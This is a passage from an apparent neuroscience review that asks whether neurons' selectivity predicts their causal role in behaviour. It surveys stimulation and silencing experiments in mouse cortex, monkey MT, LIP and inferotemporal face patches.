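The ensembles don't seem strictly necessary for the behaviour, although Carrillo-Reid and colleagues suggest that they appear to be both necessary and sufficient. In their experiment, activating neurons outside the Go ensemble reduced how often it responded from 88% of presentations to about 4%. Yet a performance score of 66.8% means that the mice still licked on at least two-thirds of Go trials. They must usually have recognized the stripes without this ensemble, probably with help from neurons that the experimenters weren't imaging.

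### Neurons that follow the choice

Experimenters can also select neurons by how they relate to the animal's decision. Buetfering, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Behaviorally relevant decision coding in primary somatosensory cortex neurons*, recorded from the touch cortex of mice that were telling textures apart. They found stimulus neurons, which signalled the texture regardless of the mouse's choice, intermingled with decision neurons, which signalled the choice regardless of the texture. Stimulating decision neurons improved the mice's performance.

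A correlation with choice may be a better guide to causal importance than a correlation with the stimulus, but the improvement alone does not show this. We would also need to know what happens when light activates the same number of stimulus neurons, and the same number of neurons that signal neither stimulus nor choice. The timing of stimulation could matter too. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) demonstrates a system, also in a texture task, that uses ongoing activity to guide stimulation. Experimenters could use it to intervene only on trials where the mouse seems likely to make an error.

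### A nearly matched comparison

Gauld and colleagues came closest to comparing groups that differed only in tuning. In their main experiment, the whiskers on both sides moved at once, and the mouse reported which side had moved more. They measured each neuron's preference as the probability that its response to one side would exceed its response to the other, so 0.5 means no preference. About 14% of neurons significantly preferred the opposite side of the face, another 14% preferred the same side, and 72% had no significant preference.

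In each session, they picked the 30 light-responsive neurons that most favoured the opposite side and the 30 that most favoured the same side. They activated one group or the other on trials that were so difficult that the mice were close to guessing:

| Group activated | Neurons that responded | Trials on which mice reported the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56% |
| Opposite-side preference | 19.3 | 56% |
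| Same-side preference | 19.1 | 58% |

If later stages used these neurons' signals according to their tuning, stimulating the first group should have increased reports of the opposite side, and stimulating the second should have reduced them. Neither had a significant effect on average over 52 sessions in 13 mice. However, the more neurons the light activated, the more the mice favoured the opposite side, whichever group the neurons belonged to. The correlation was 0.3, so the number of activated neurons accounted for about 9% of the variation in the mice's bias.

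When the experimenters counted each kind of neuron separately, only the number of active neurons without a preference predicted the bias. These neurons had not responded to whisker movements, licks or rewards during the task, so selectivity did not predict causal importance in this experiment.

However, this was a weak test of tuning. Neurons with a strong preference rarely responded well to the light, so most of the activated cells in both groups had no significant preference. The groups differed by only 0.083 on the preference scale, about a fifth of the 0.41 gap between neurons with a significant preference for the opposite side (0.72 on average) and those that preferred the same side (0.31). With so few selective neurons active, the experiment could easily have missed their influence.

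Gauld and colleagues also found that moving the whiskers strongly reduced the unselective neurons' response to the light, which suggests that inhibition keeps these neurons quiet during the task. In the readout formula, they may have a substantial weight but almost no activity, so they could influence the choice when stimulated and still be unnecessary on ordinary trials.

The result seems to conflict with the finding from visual cortex, where activating neurons outside the relevant ensemble made mice perform worse. Gauld and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks may explain this. When a mouse compares touches to its left and right whiskers, any extra spikes in one hemisphere could count as evidence for the opposite side. In the visual task, the mouse has to distinguish two orientations in the same place. Both activate the same patch of cortex, so total activity there is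 less informative and tuning should matter more.

Some newer experiments control the tuning of the stimulated neurons better, but they measure the effect of stimulation on other neurons instead of on behaviour. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), a decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the activity evoked by stimulating tuned groups when no picture was shown. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports that activating neurons with a shared preference can have opposite effects on the surrounding network, depending on how many are activated. Comparing tuned and untuned groups at only one size could therefore be misleading.

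*Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025) applies a similar design to behaviour by stimulating neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in movement. The experimenters trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether a mouse was pushing or pulling, and selected the neurons with the largest weights for each action. They then stimulated the "push" group, the "pull" group or neither as the mouse's force crossed a threshold. This can test whether groups with opposite preferences have different effects. Stimulating a third group of the same size, with weights near zero, would also test whether strongly selective neurons have larger effects than unselective ones.

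## Silencing motion-selective and decision-related areas

Stimulation can show that extra activity in selective neurons biases a decision, but researchers must silence those neurons to test whether the animal needs them. MT was an obvious place to start because recordings had suggested that monkeys rely on its neurons to judge motion.

### Neurons as sensitive as the monkey

Newsome and colleagues compared how well single MT neurons and the monkey discriminated direction on the same trials of the moving-dot task. For each neuron, they calculated how accurately an imaginary observer could judge the direction from its spikes. The observer compares the neuron with an "antineuron", which responds in the same way but prefers the opposite direction, and chooses the preferred direction of whichever fires more. The observer's accuracy is the probability that a response drawn at random from the neuron's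 preferred-direction trials exceeds one drawn from its opposite-direction (null) trials.

One neuron reached 82% correct at 4.4% coherence, while the monkey needed 6.1%. Of 60 neurons in two monkeys, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) extended the comparison to 216 neurons in three monkeys and again found that most were about as sensitive as the animal.

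This is odd, because a monkey that averaged many such neurons should do much better than any one of them. If 100 equally sensitive neurons have independent noise, their average is ten times as sensitive as a single neuron. But neurons share some of their noise. If each has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average of $n$ neurons is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{average}} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c\right]$$

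With a correlation of 0.2, this variance never falls below a fifth of $\sigma^2$, so even a very large pool is only about 2.2 times as sensitive as one neuron. Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkeys might use either a few neurons with independent noise or a much larger pool with shared noise. In a large pool, losing a few neurons would make almost no difference, however sensitive they were.

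### Choice probability

A monkey's choices vary even when the stimulus stays the same, and so do its neurons' responses. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT*, measured whether the two vary together. They took trials with the same coherence and direction and sorted each neuron's responses by the monkey's choice. The neuron's *choice probability* is the chance that a response picked at random from the "preferred" choices is larger than one picked at random from the "null" choices:

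$$CP = P(r_{\text{preferred choice}} > r_{\text{null choice}})$$

Suppose a neuron fires 12, 15 and 18 spikes on three trials that end in a preferred choice, and 10, 13 and 16 on three that end in a null choice. If each preferred-choice trial is paired with each null-choice trial, the preferred-choice trial has more spikes in six of the nine pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's fluctuations have no relation to the choice.

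Across 299 neurons in four monkeys, the average choice probability was about 0.55. The neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Neurons with lower motion thresholds tended to have higher choice probabilities (correlation −0.33), although only two of the four monkeys showed this pattern individually.

Britten and colleagues thought the fluctuations in MT helped cause the choices, and they tested several other explanations. Choice probability was about the same when they repeated identical dots on every trial, so it did not come from chance differences between displays. It fell slightly below 0.5 when they placed the dots outside the neuron's receptive field. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas they expected feedback from a developing decision to make the difference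 grow during the trial.

However, these controls do not rule out shared noise. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons, and each pair has a correlation of 0.2. A neuron in this pool has a correlation of 0.46 with the average. A neuron outside the pool has a readout weight of 0, but if it also has a correlation of 0.2 with each neuron in the pool, its correlation with the average is 0.44. The two neurons would have almost the same choice probability, although silencing the second would have no effect on the decision.

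Activity can also reach MT from areas that are preparing the response. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* compares each neuron's choice probability with the angle between its receptive field and the eye movement that reported its preferred direction. Choice probability was highest when that eye movement went towards the receptive field, and often below 0.5 when it went the opposite way. This relationship emerged with training, so part of the signal seems to reflect where the monkey is about to look.

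Hou and colleagues tried to separate causal from non-causal contributions by silencing MT or V4 with muscimol. They calculated choice probability from the strength of electrical oscillations in the tissue, which persist when the local neurons stop firing. In the 30–70 hertz band, choice probability was 0.526 before the injection and 0.521 after. The silenced neurons could no longer send spikes to other areas, so the signal that remained in the silenced area could not have affected the choice.

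After muscimol, choice probability in the 70–150 hertz band fell from 0.521 to chance (0.501). Hou and colleagues interpret the lost signal as a causal contribution to the decision. That is plausible, but oscillations in this band closely follow local spiking, and muscimol would have abolished those spikes even if feedback caused them. The result is better evidence that some choice-related activity has no causal role than that the rest has one.

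### What lesions of MT did

Newsome and Paré tested whether monkeys need MT to judge motion by injecting ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills neurons, into it. Newsome and colleagues report that a single injection usually destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before to judge whether dots were moving up or down. The deficit appeared only in the half of the visual field opposite the lesion. There, the monkey could still judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes as well as before, so the lesion had not impaired vision in general. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

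With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. In another monkey, Newsome and Paré destroyed all of MT on one side with several injections. That monkey's thresholds rose permanently, but the lasting deficit was smaller than the one in the first week. Some of the recovery must therefore have depended on pathways outside MT.

MT is thus necessary for the best performance on this task, but monkeys can still judge motion without it. Because the lesions destroyed neurons with every preferred direction, they show what MT contributes as a whole, but not whether its most selective neurons contribute most. Newsome and colleagues also considered whether MT only supplies a steady, non-specific input to another area that judges the motion. The microstimulation results count against this, because such an input would not explain why the current biased choices towards each site's preferred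 direction.

### Training can make MT dispensable

Whether a monkey needs MT for a task can change while the tuning of MT neurons stays the same. In *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*, Wallisch and Movshon (2008) discuss an experiment by Chowdhury and DeAngelis that used the two depth tasks described earlier. Monkeys first learned the coarse task, which involves depth relative to the point of gaze. Injecting muscimol into MT then made them worse at it.

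The same monkeys then learned the fine task, which involves depth relative to the surroundings. After this training, muscimol in MT impaired neither task, although recordings showed no change in how MT neurons responded.

Chowdhury and DeAngelis concluded that training had changed the readout. In their view, MT provides poor information for the fine task, so the monkeys learned to rely on neurons elsewhere and then used them for the coarse task too. Wallisch and Movshon suggest V4 or IT as the new source, since researchers have found relative-depth signals there and both areas have far more neurons than MT.

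The silencing results fit two versions of this explanation. Later stages may have stopped using MT, which would make its neurons like unit A in the toy system, with a weight of 0. Or they may have kept using MT but gained another source that could replace it, as B2 can replace B1 under reader 1. Stimulating MT after the fine training would help distinguish the two, because it should still bias coarse judgements if MT has kept its weight.

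In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) found a similar effect of experience on motion judgements. Silencing MT had little effect after monkeys had trained with moving stripes, but severely impaired their judgements after they had trained with moving dots. One plausible reason is that areas such as V1 can signal the direction of stripes well enough, whereas judging the dots requires combining many brief local movements across space and time.

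Liu and Pack also found that microstimulation of MT either biased the monkeys' judgements or only added noise, depending on training. If training had affected only whether the monkeys had a backup for MT, microstimulation should have biased their judgements in both cases. The readout therefore seems to have changed, and Liu and Pack concluded that it had shifted between MT and lower-level areas.

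An animal's earlier training may determine whether it uses MT for a new task. Wallisch and Movshon point out that the monkeys in the depth experiment had also learned to judge motion, which may have led them to use MT for depth. They suggest that monkeys first trained to distinguish textures might never have relied on MT.

### Silencing neurons that follow the decision

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex involved in attention and planning eye movements, follow a decision more closely than MT neurons do. Each responds when the monkey plans to look at a particular part of the visual field. If a choice target is there, the neuron's firing rises gradually as evidence for that choice accumulates, and faster when the motion is stronger. A running total in Ditterich and colleagues' model should rise the same way, so many researchers thought that LIP might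 compute the decision.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP and then silenced them in the same two monkeys (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*). They injected muscimol where they had found each area's most typical neurons, and confirmed with an electrode array that firing had stopped. They estimated that each injection silenced tissue up to 2.5 millimetres away.

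| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT greatly reduced sensitivity, measured as the slope of the psychometric curve. Performance recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field outside the silenced region. Silencing LIP changed neither the slope nor the balance between the two choices. With 21 sessions, the experiment should have detected anything close to the effect in MT, but it could have missed a loss of sensitivity of up to roughly 10%.

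Katz and colleagues also checked that the drug had affected LIP, using another task in which the monkeys could look at either of two targets. Silencing LIP reduced choices of targets on the opposite side by about 9 percentage points on average and made eye movements to that side slightly less accurate. But the monkeys' ability to judge motion did not seem to depend on the silenced neurons.

In this comparison, choice probability was therefore a worse guide to causal importance than motion selectivity was. Two areas are too few to show that choice probability is generally misleading, but they do show that an area's activity can correlate strongly with choice even when silencing the area has little or no effect. LIP might receive a copy of a decision that other areas compute, or several areas might accumulate the evidence in parallel. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique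 causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports a related negative result for judgements of number, although researchers have described number-selective neurons in LIP.

Stimulating LIP does affect decisions about motion. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys while one choice target was in the part of the visual field the neurons represented. Stimulation shifted choices toward that target by the equivalent of adding 2.1% coherent motion in one monkey and 1.0% in the other. It also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices of the other target. It did not trigger eye movements or change their timing in a simple task without a decision.

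At sites with similar effects on response time, stimulating MT shifted choices by an average of 11.1% coherence, compared with 1.6% for LIP. In Hanks and colleagues' model, current in MT adds evidence at every moment, while current in LIP starts the running total about 17% of the way to the threshold. LIP could therefore be sufficient to bias the decision without being necessary for it, like B1 under reader 1. Alternatively, Katz and colleagues suggest that current in LIP may have influenced the decision by activating connected areas.

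### Compensation in LIP

Katz and colleagues placed a choice target, not the moving stimulus, in the part of the visual field affected by the silencing. Zhou and Freedman (2019) tested both arrangements and found that silencing LIP impaired decisions more when the moving stimulus was in the affected part. This suggests that LIP helps to evaluate what the monkey sees as well as choose where it looks, and that Katz and colleagues tested the less sensitive arrangement.

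Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, kept a choice target in the part of the visual field represented by the silenced neurons but tracked the monkeys' behaviour trial by trial. They silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys, using muscimol in three and an engineered receptor that suppresses neurons in response to a drug in the fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two lights had appeared first.

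In the first 100 trials after the first treatment, every monkey chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right on about 60% of trials when that target was correct and on 80–100% when the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although LIP was still silenced. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. Averaging over whole sessions, or over many sessions, could therefore make LIP seem unnecessary.

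Other neurons must have compensated, but the experiment did not identify them. They could have been in the opposite LIP, in frontal areas with similar responses, or in the part of LIP that the drug did not reach. The compensation was specific to the task. When offered a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred the one on the side of the silenced hemisphere.

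This does not fully explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, and silencing still had no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many relevant neurons, since their own injections silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex. They also suggest that the motion in the earlier task was so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to accumulate evidence. They did not directly test either explanation.

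The two groups also disagree about what a side bias means. Katz and colleagues saw a similar bias when monkeys chose freely between targets, so LIP might affect which side a monkey favours without helping it to judge motion. Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent loss of sensitivity, which fits this view. But they argue that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere also represents evidence for both answers, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias. Silencing both sides at once would test this explanation more directly.

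Silencing another area whose activity tracks the decision had a clearer effect. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that after muscimol was injected into one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, monkeys needed 31.9% more evidence to choose the target on the opposite side. This estimate comes from a model fitted to their choices and response times. The colliculus may therefore help end a decision even if it does not accumulate the evidence.

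### Brief suppression in MT

Compensation can happen even faster than in LIP. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions. The light came on in a random half of trials and affected neurons within 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres of the fibre. Across 23 sites, it reduced the combined firing of nearby neurons by a third on average. This design comes closer than lesions or muscimol to testing whether a particular preference matters, because it mainly removes evidence for one direction.

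As expected, the monkeys chose the suppressed neurons' preferred direction less often. On trials where the light reduced firing by more than about 45%, the effect was equivalent to removing 2.1% coherent dots. On some trials, the monkeys could take a small, certain reward instead of risking a larger one on their judgement. The light changed how often they took the certain reward roughly as a change in the dots would have, so it seems to have affected their confidence as well as their choices.

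The bias weakened over tens of minutes and was mostly absent on trials where the dots and the light lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. If later stages had kept weighting MT in the same way, longer suppression should have removed more evidence. Fetsch and colleagues therefore suggest that the readout adjusted during the trial. A monkey might, for example, have given more weight to neurons the light did not reach.

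So an experiment that used only long displays could have missed these neurons' contribution. Silencing does not always have fleeting effects, though. Muscimol in MT caused severe deficits in Katz and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it silenced neurons with every preferred direction across a much larger region and left few alternatives for that part of the visual field.

### When silencing disturbs other areas

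Silencing an area can also make it look necessary when it normally contributes nothing specific to the behaviour, because suddenly losing the input it provides can disrupt other areas (diaschisis). Brain imaging in monkeys has shown that silencing one parietal area reduced activity as far away as IT.

Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing motor cortex in rats disrupted learned movements that rats could still perform after permanently losing the same area. The circuits that produced the movements apparently did not need motor cortex, but suddenly silencing it disturbed them. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) discuss this problem in a review of experiments that manipulate neural circuits.

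Recovery after a lesion therefore has two possible explanations. Other neurons may have taken over from the lost ones, in which case the area did contribute before the lesion. Or the area may never have contributed, and the early deficit came from a disturbance elsewhere that later settled. For MT, the first explanation is more convincing. The deficit affected judgments of motion but not of the orientation of stationary stripes, and only in the matching half of the visual field. Losing all of MT on one side also left a permanent impairment.

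## Silencing face patches and other parts of inferotemporal cortex

The lesions and muscimol injections in MT did not show whether an area's most selective neurons matter most. IT allows a better test, because an experimenter can compare how a monkey's behaviour changes after silencing a cluster of face neurons and after silencing nearby tissue with little preference for faces.

### Telling male faces from female faces

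In a 2015 experiment by Afraz and colleagues, two macaques looked at the centre of a screen while a computer-generated face appeared to the left or right for 100 milliseconds, then reported with an eye movement whether the face was male or female. The experimenters made the difference subtle enough that the monkeys were right on 85–95% of trials. On a random half of the trials, a laser briefly suppressed the neurons at one site in inferotemporal cortex. The site had many face neurons in 17 sessions (an average *d′* for faces against objects of at least 1) and fewer in the other 23.

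| Target of the laser | Loss of accuracy, face on the opposite side from the suppressed hemisphere | Loss of accuracy, face on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Many face neurons | 2.0 percentage points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Few face neurons | 0.35 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

Only faces on the opposite side were harder to judge, as expected from IT neurons, which respond less than half as strongly to pictures on their own side. The light removed a similar share of spikes at both kinds of site, so weaker suppression can't explain why the sites with few face neurons had no detectable effect. Heating doesn't explain the deficit either, because in one monkey, accuracy didn't change when the experimenters shone the laser on face sites before making the neurons sensitive to light.

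The loss also increased with selectivity. Across all 40 sessions, face selectivity had a correlation of −0.46 with the change in accuracy, so it accounted for about 21% of the variation. A line fitted to the data gives a loss of 0.3 percentage points at a site with no face selectivity and 3.1 at the most selective site.

Muscimol produced a larger deficit. After six injections into the centre of the face cluster, the monkeys were 5.5 percentage points less accurate for faces on the side opposite the injection than for faces on the same side. Six injections at least 2 millimetres from the cluster had no detectable effect.

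These results are slightly puzzling, because a neuron that distinguishes faces from objects need not distinguish one face from another. Shi and colleagues describe one possible explanation, that the brain first detects a face and only then analyses its features. Silencing the detectors would then impair every judgement about faces, even if the detectors carried no information about gender. Alternatively, the face clusters may also contain the neurons with the most information about gender. Afraz told MIT News that silencing a bit of cortex does more harm when that bit encodes the face's gender more explicitly.

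To test this second explanation, Afraz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to judge gender from the activity in each of 16 small subregions. How well it did so had a correlation of −0.60 with the change in the monkeys' accuracy, compared with −0.57 for face selectivity. With only 16 subregions, this difference is too small to be meaningful. The two predictors were also correlated with each other (0.58), so the experiment could not separate them. Shi and colleagues' recordings suggest that both explanations could be partly right. The same cells first signal how face-like a picture is and then carry finer information about the individual face, so a 200-millisecond laser pulse may well have disrupted both signals.

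### Finding faces in clutter

Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, tested whether monkeys need face neurons to detect faces. Two macaques had three seconds to find and touch a face among 24 objects on a touchscreen attached to their home cage. The experimenters blended the objects into a patterned background at ten levels of visibility. In other blocks, the target was a macaque body or a shoe. The experimenters made 11 injections of muscimol into the middle face patch ML, in one hemisphere at a time. They tracked the drug's spread with a tracer visible in MRI scans and found that the drug covered 44% of the patch on average.

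Face detection fell by about 11%. The visibility at which the monkeys found half of the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45. At a visibility of 0.85, they did only as well as they normally did at 0.49. Detection of bodies and shoes did not fall significantly, and the drop for faces was significantly larger than the drop for either. Ten injections just outside ML had no significant effect.

In this experiment, the patch's preference correctly predicted the category in which performance would drop most. The deficit may not have been limited to faces, however, because performance on bodies and shoes also fell slightly on average. Sadagopan and colleagues suggest that some muscimol may have reached neighbouring body patches. If monkeys use whatever information a patch carries, as Afraz and colleagues suspect, they might also use face neurons a little to recognize other things.

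The deficit shrank by about 1% with each session. The monkeys could move their eyes freely, so they may have learned to rely more on the intact hemisphere. They may also have learned to find faces by simpler features that other areas represent. The experimenters did not track the monkeys' eyes and could not distinguish these possibilities.

### Looking at faces

In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, Azadi, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of two macaques as they looked freely at pictures for 10 seconds each. Monkeys, like people, normally spend most of this time looking at faces, especially the eyes. After the experimenters injected 10 microlitres of muscimol into the middle face patch of one hemisphere, the monkeys looked longer at the eye on the same side as the injection. The difference in looking time between the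 two eyes shifted by 1.4 seconds in one monkey and 1.0 in the other. Injecting the same volume into a control area had no significant effect in the first monkey and a weaker one (0.4 seconds) in the second.

When a monkey looks at the eye on the right of the picture, most of the face lies to the left of its gaze and is represented mainly in the right hemisphere. To explain the result, Azadi and colleagues suggest that silencing face neurons in that hemisphere would make the other eye less likely to attract the monkey's gaze, so the monkey would keep looking at the same eye. They did not record from the neurons, so this is still a hypothesis.

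The monkeys found faces as quickly as before and spent as much of their time looking at them. Injecting 5 microlitres had no detectable effect on how they looked at faces, although the same volume and concentration had impaired face detection in Sadagopan and colleagues' experiment. The faces in the 2024 experiment were fully visible, whereas many in the earlier one were hard to see. Whether monkeys need ML to find a face may therefore depend on how visible it is. When the face is obvious, the remaining face neurons may be enough to find it, or its contrast with the background may draw the monkey's gaze without them.

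Azadi and colleagues found no clear change in how the monkeys looked at other objects, but this test was weaker because they could not align and average the results across objects of different shapes, as they could with faces. In one monkey, they did report a change for a picture of a sightseeing telescope whose two eyepieces look like eyes. This is only one picture, but the change would be expected if the silenced neurons respond to anything that resembles a face.

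### Silencing one patch alters the others

Silencing can also disturb distant areas. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, Liu, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) measured this for face patches by combining muscimol with functional MRI in two macaques. They silenced two patches in the middle of the temporal lobe, including ML, and two further forward, separately and in pairs. They then measured how strongly all four responded to faces and to objects.

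Silencing both middle patches reduced the two anterior patches' responses to faces and objects, which suggests that the anterior patches depend on the middle ones for much of their visual input. Silencing both anterior patches reduced the middle patches' responses to faces but not to objects. This made the middle patches less selective, so part of their preference for faces seems to come from feedback from the anterior patches. Silencing had little effect on patches in the other hemisphere or on nearby regions that prefer objects.

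Liu and colleagues also found that silencing ML alone weakened responses to faces in all three other patches. When an injection into ML impairs face detection, the cause may therefore be reduced activity in the anterior patches as well as in ML. ML is still necessary in that case, but its importance depends partly on which areas it sends input to, which cannot be determined by recording the tuning of its neurons.

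### Twenty-five sites with no chosen preference

Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, silenced 25 sites across the underside of IT in two macaques, one at a time. They chose the sites without looking for any particular preference, whereas experiments on face patches target regions already known to prefer faces. Each injection of 1 microlitre of muscimol strongly suppressed a region about 2.5 millimetres across.

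The monkeys had to recognize five objects: a bear, an elephant, a dog, an aeroplane and a chair. A test picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 100 milliseconds, showing one object at a random angle, size and position against an unrelated background. The monkey then saw standard views of two objects and had to look at the one that had been in the picture. Each of the ten possible pairs of objects counted as one task. The monkeys did six tasks in most experiments and all ten in some. The tasks were mixed at random, so the monkey didn't know which pair was coming.

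Rajalingham and DiCarlo measured performance with a behavioural version of *d′*. For a bear-or-dog task, it is

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of bear pictures for which the monkey chooses "bear", the false alarm rate is the share of dog pictures for which it chooses "bear", and $Z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A monkey that is right on 85% of both kinds of picture has a *d′* of about 2.07. If *d′* falls by 0.2, it is right on about 82.5%.

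The average loss over all sites and tasks was 0.2. It was 0.26 when the object's centre was on the opposite side from the injection and 0.17 when it was on the same side. Because the monkeys were still slowly improving, the experimenters compared each injection day with the average of two sessions, one the day before and one two days after. Eighteen control experiments without injections showed no significant loss.

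This average hides large differences between tasks. Simply picking the worst task at each site would exaggerate them, since chance makes some tasks look worse than they are. Rajalingham and DiCarlo therefore used half of the trials to identify the most and least affected task at each site, and the other half to measure the loss:

| Pictures included | Loss of *d′* on the most affected task | Loss of *d′* on the least affected task |
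|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Object on the opposite side | 0.56 | 0.14 |

For the monkey that normally gets 85% right, a loss of 0.44 would mean a fall to about 79%.

They also estimated how many tasks each site affected, using a sparsity index:

$$S = \frac{1 - \dfrac{(\text{mean of } x)^2}{\text{mean of } x^2}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{N}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of losses on the $N$ tasks. The index is 0 if the losses are all equal and 1 if only one task is affected. The average across sites was 0.71. Random error can make a uniform loss look uneven, so Rajalingham and DiCarlo simulated data with the same amount of noise and different numbers of affected tasks. The simulation that matched best had losses on about 25% of the tasks, which is one or two of the six per site. Different sites affected different tasks, so no object was especially vulnerable overall.

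Injections less than a millimetre apart produced nearly the same pattern of losses, with a correlation of 0.92 after correction for noise. The similarity declined as the distance between injections increased to several millimetres. Neurons that matter for the same task must therefore be near each other, even in parts of IT without an obvious category preference.

### Size of the response or discriminability?

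At 11 of the sites, Rajalingham and DiCarlo had also recorded how nearby neurons responded to the same pictures. This let them examine whether silencing a site does most harm to tasks with objects that make its neurons fire strongly, or to tasks with objects that can be told apart by its neurons' responses.

Consider a made-up site whose neurons fire on average 20 spikes to bears, 19 to dogs, 8 to chairs and 2 to aeroplanes, with a standard deviation of 2 in each case:

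| Task | Average response to the two objects | Neural *d′* between them |
|---|---|---|
| Bear or dog | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Chair or aeroplane | 5 | 3 |

Silencing this site should mainly impair the bear-or-dog task under the first idea and the chair-or-aeroplane task under the second. The site's selectivity index is 0.35, with bears as the preferred class, but a single index can't predict which task silencing will impair.

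Rajalingham and DiCarlo tested two versions of the first idea, one using the average response to the two objects and the other giving more weight to recording sites that discriminated well overall. Neither significantly predicted the pattern of losses. They tested the second idea with linear classifiers trained to tell the two objects apart. In one version the classifier used the average activity of all the nearby recording sites, in another each site had its own classifier, and in the third a single classifier combined all the sites. All three versions predicted the losses significantly. The same classifiers did not predict the losses when they used recordings from a distant part of IT, so the successful predictions didn't just reflect which tasks are difficult in general.

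This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. A site can respond strongly to animals but contribute little to telling one animal from another. The result also fits the idea that later stages give more weight to informative neurons. Monkeys don't always use the information neurons carry, as the fine depth task showed in MT, but in these tasks the information near each site helped predict its causal role.

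Afraz and colleagues note that such a relationship need not hold in every area. Silencing V1 would impair object recognition even though its neurons don't represent objects in a form that a linear classifier can easily use. In their view, the success of linear classifiers in IT suggests that its activity is fairly close to the form the brain uses to make the judgement.

The comparison covers only 11 sites, and the experimenters chose the distance within which a recording counted as "nearby" to fit the losses as well as possible. They did this separately for every version, which should not favour either idea, and they report similar results without this fitting. The predictions also concern only which tasks suffer at a given site, so they do not show that sites with better discrimination cause larger losses overall. The result doesn't make selectivity useless as a guide, because a strong preference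 for one object often gives good discrimination between that object and others.

### Why the deficits are small

In the muscimol experiment on gender, the monkeys normally got about 90% right, and guessing would have given 50%. The deficit of 5.5 percentage points was therefore only about a seventh of the possible drop to chance, even though the injections targeted the largest known cluster of face neurons in IT.

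Part of the reason is that every experiment left many relevant neurons active. The laser only partly suppressed its targets, and Sadagopan and colleagues' injections covered less than half of ML, which is one of about 12 face patches in the two temporal lobes. All of these injections were also one-sided, and the other hemisphere also receives information about an object when a monkey looks straight at it or can move its eyes. Rajalingham and DiCarlo consider the deficits they found about as large as one would expect from silencing such small pieces of IT.

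But the deficit does not grow in proportion to the number of lost spikes. In a rough comparison of the two methods in the gender experiment, accuracy differed between the opposite and the same side by 3.0 percentage points with light and 5.5 with muscimol. Muscimol affected a region about three times as wide, or nine times the area, and should have stopped firing almost completely, whereas light reduced it by a third. If accuracy had fallen by the same amount for every lost spike, muscimol would have reduced the monkeys to guessing. The comparison isn't exact, because muscimol may have spread to tissue with fewer face neurons. The monkeys also had time to adjust to a drug that lasted for hours, but not to laser pulses on random trials.

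Redundancy would explain the mismatch. In a pool of 100 equally sensitive neurons where every pair has a noise correlation of 0.2, as in the MT example, silencing half the neurons increases the variance of the pool's average from 0.208 to 0.216 times that of a single neuron. If the loss doesn't shift the threshold used to read out the pool, sensitivity falls by only 2%, and an animal that was right on 90% of trials would be right on about 89.6%.

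Much larger lesions can also have modest effects. Rajalingham and DiCarlo cite an experiment in which removing most of the front part of IT on both sides reduced categorization performance by only 10–15%. In *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex*, monkeys sorted pictures that contained varying percentages of "dog". Monkeys without area TE, the front part of IT, could still do the task, but the slope of their psychometric curve was about 30% lower than intact monkeys' (8.74 versus 12.46).

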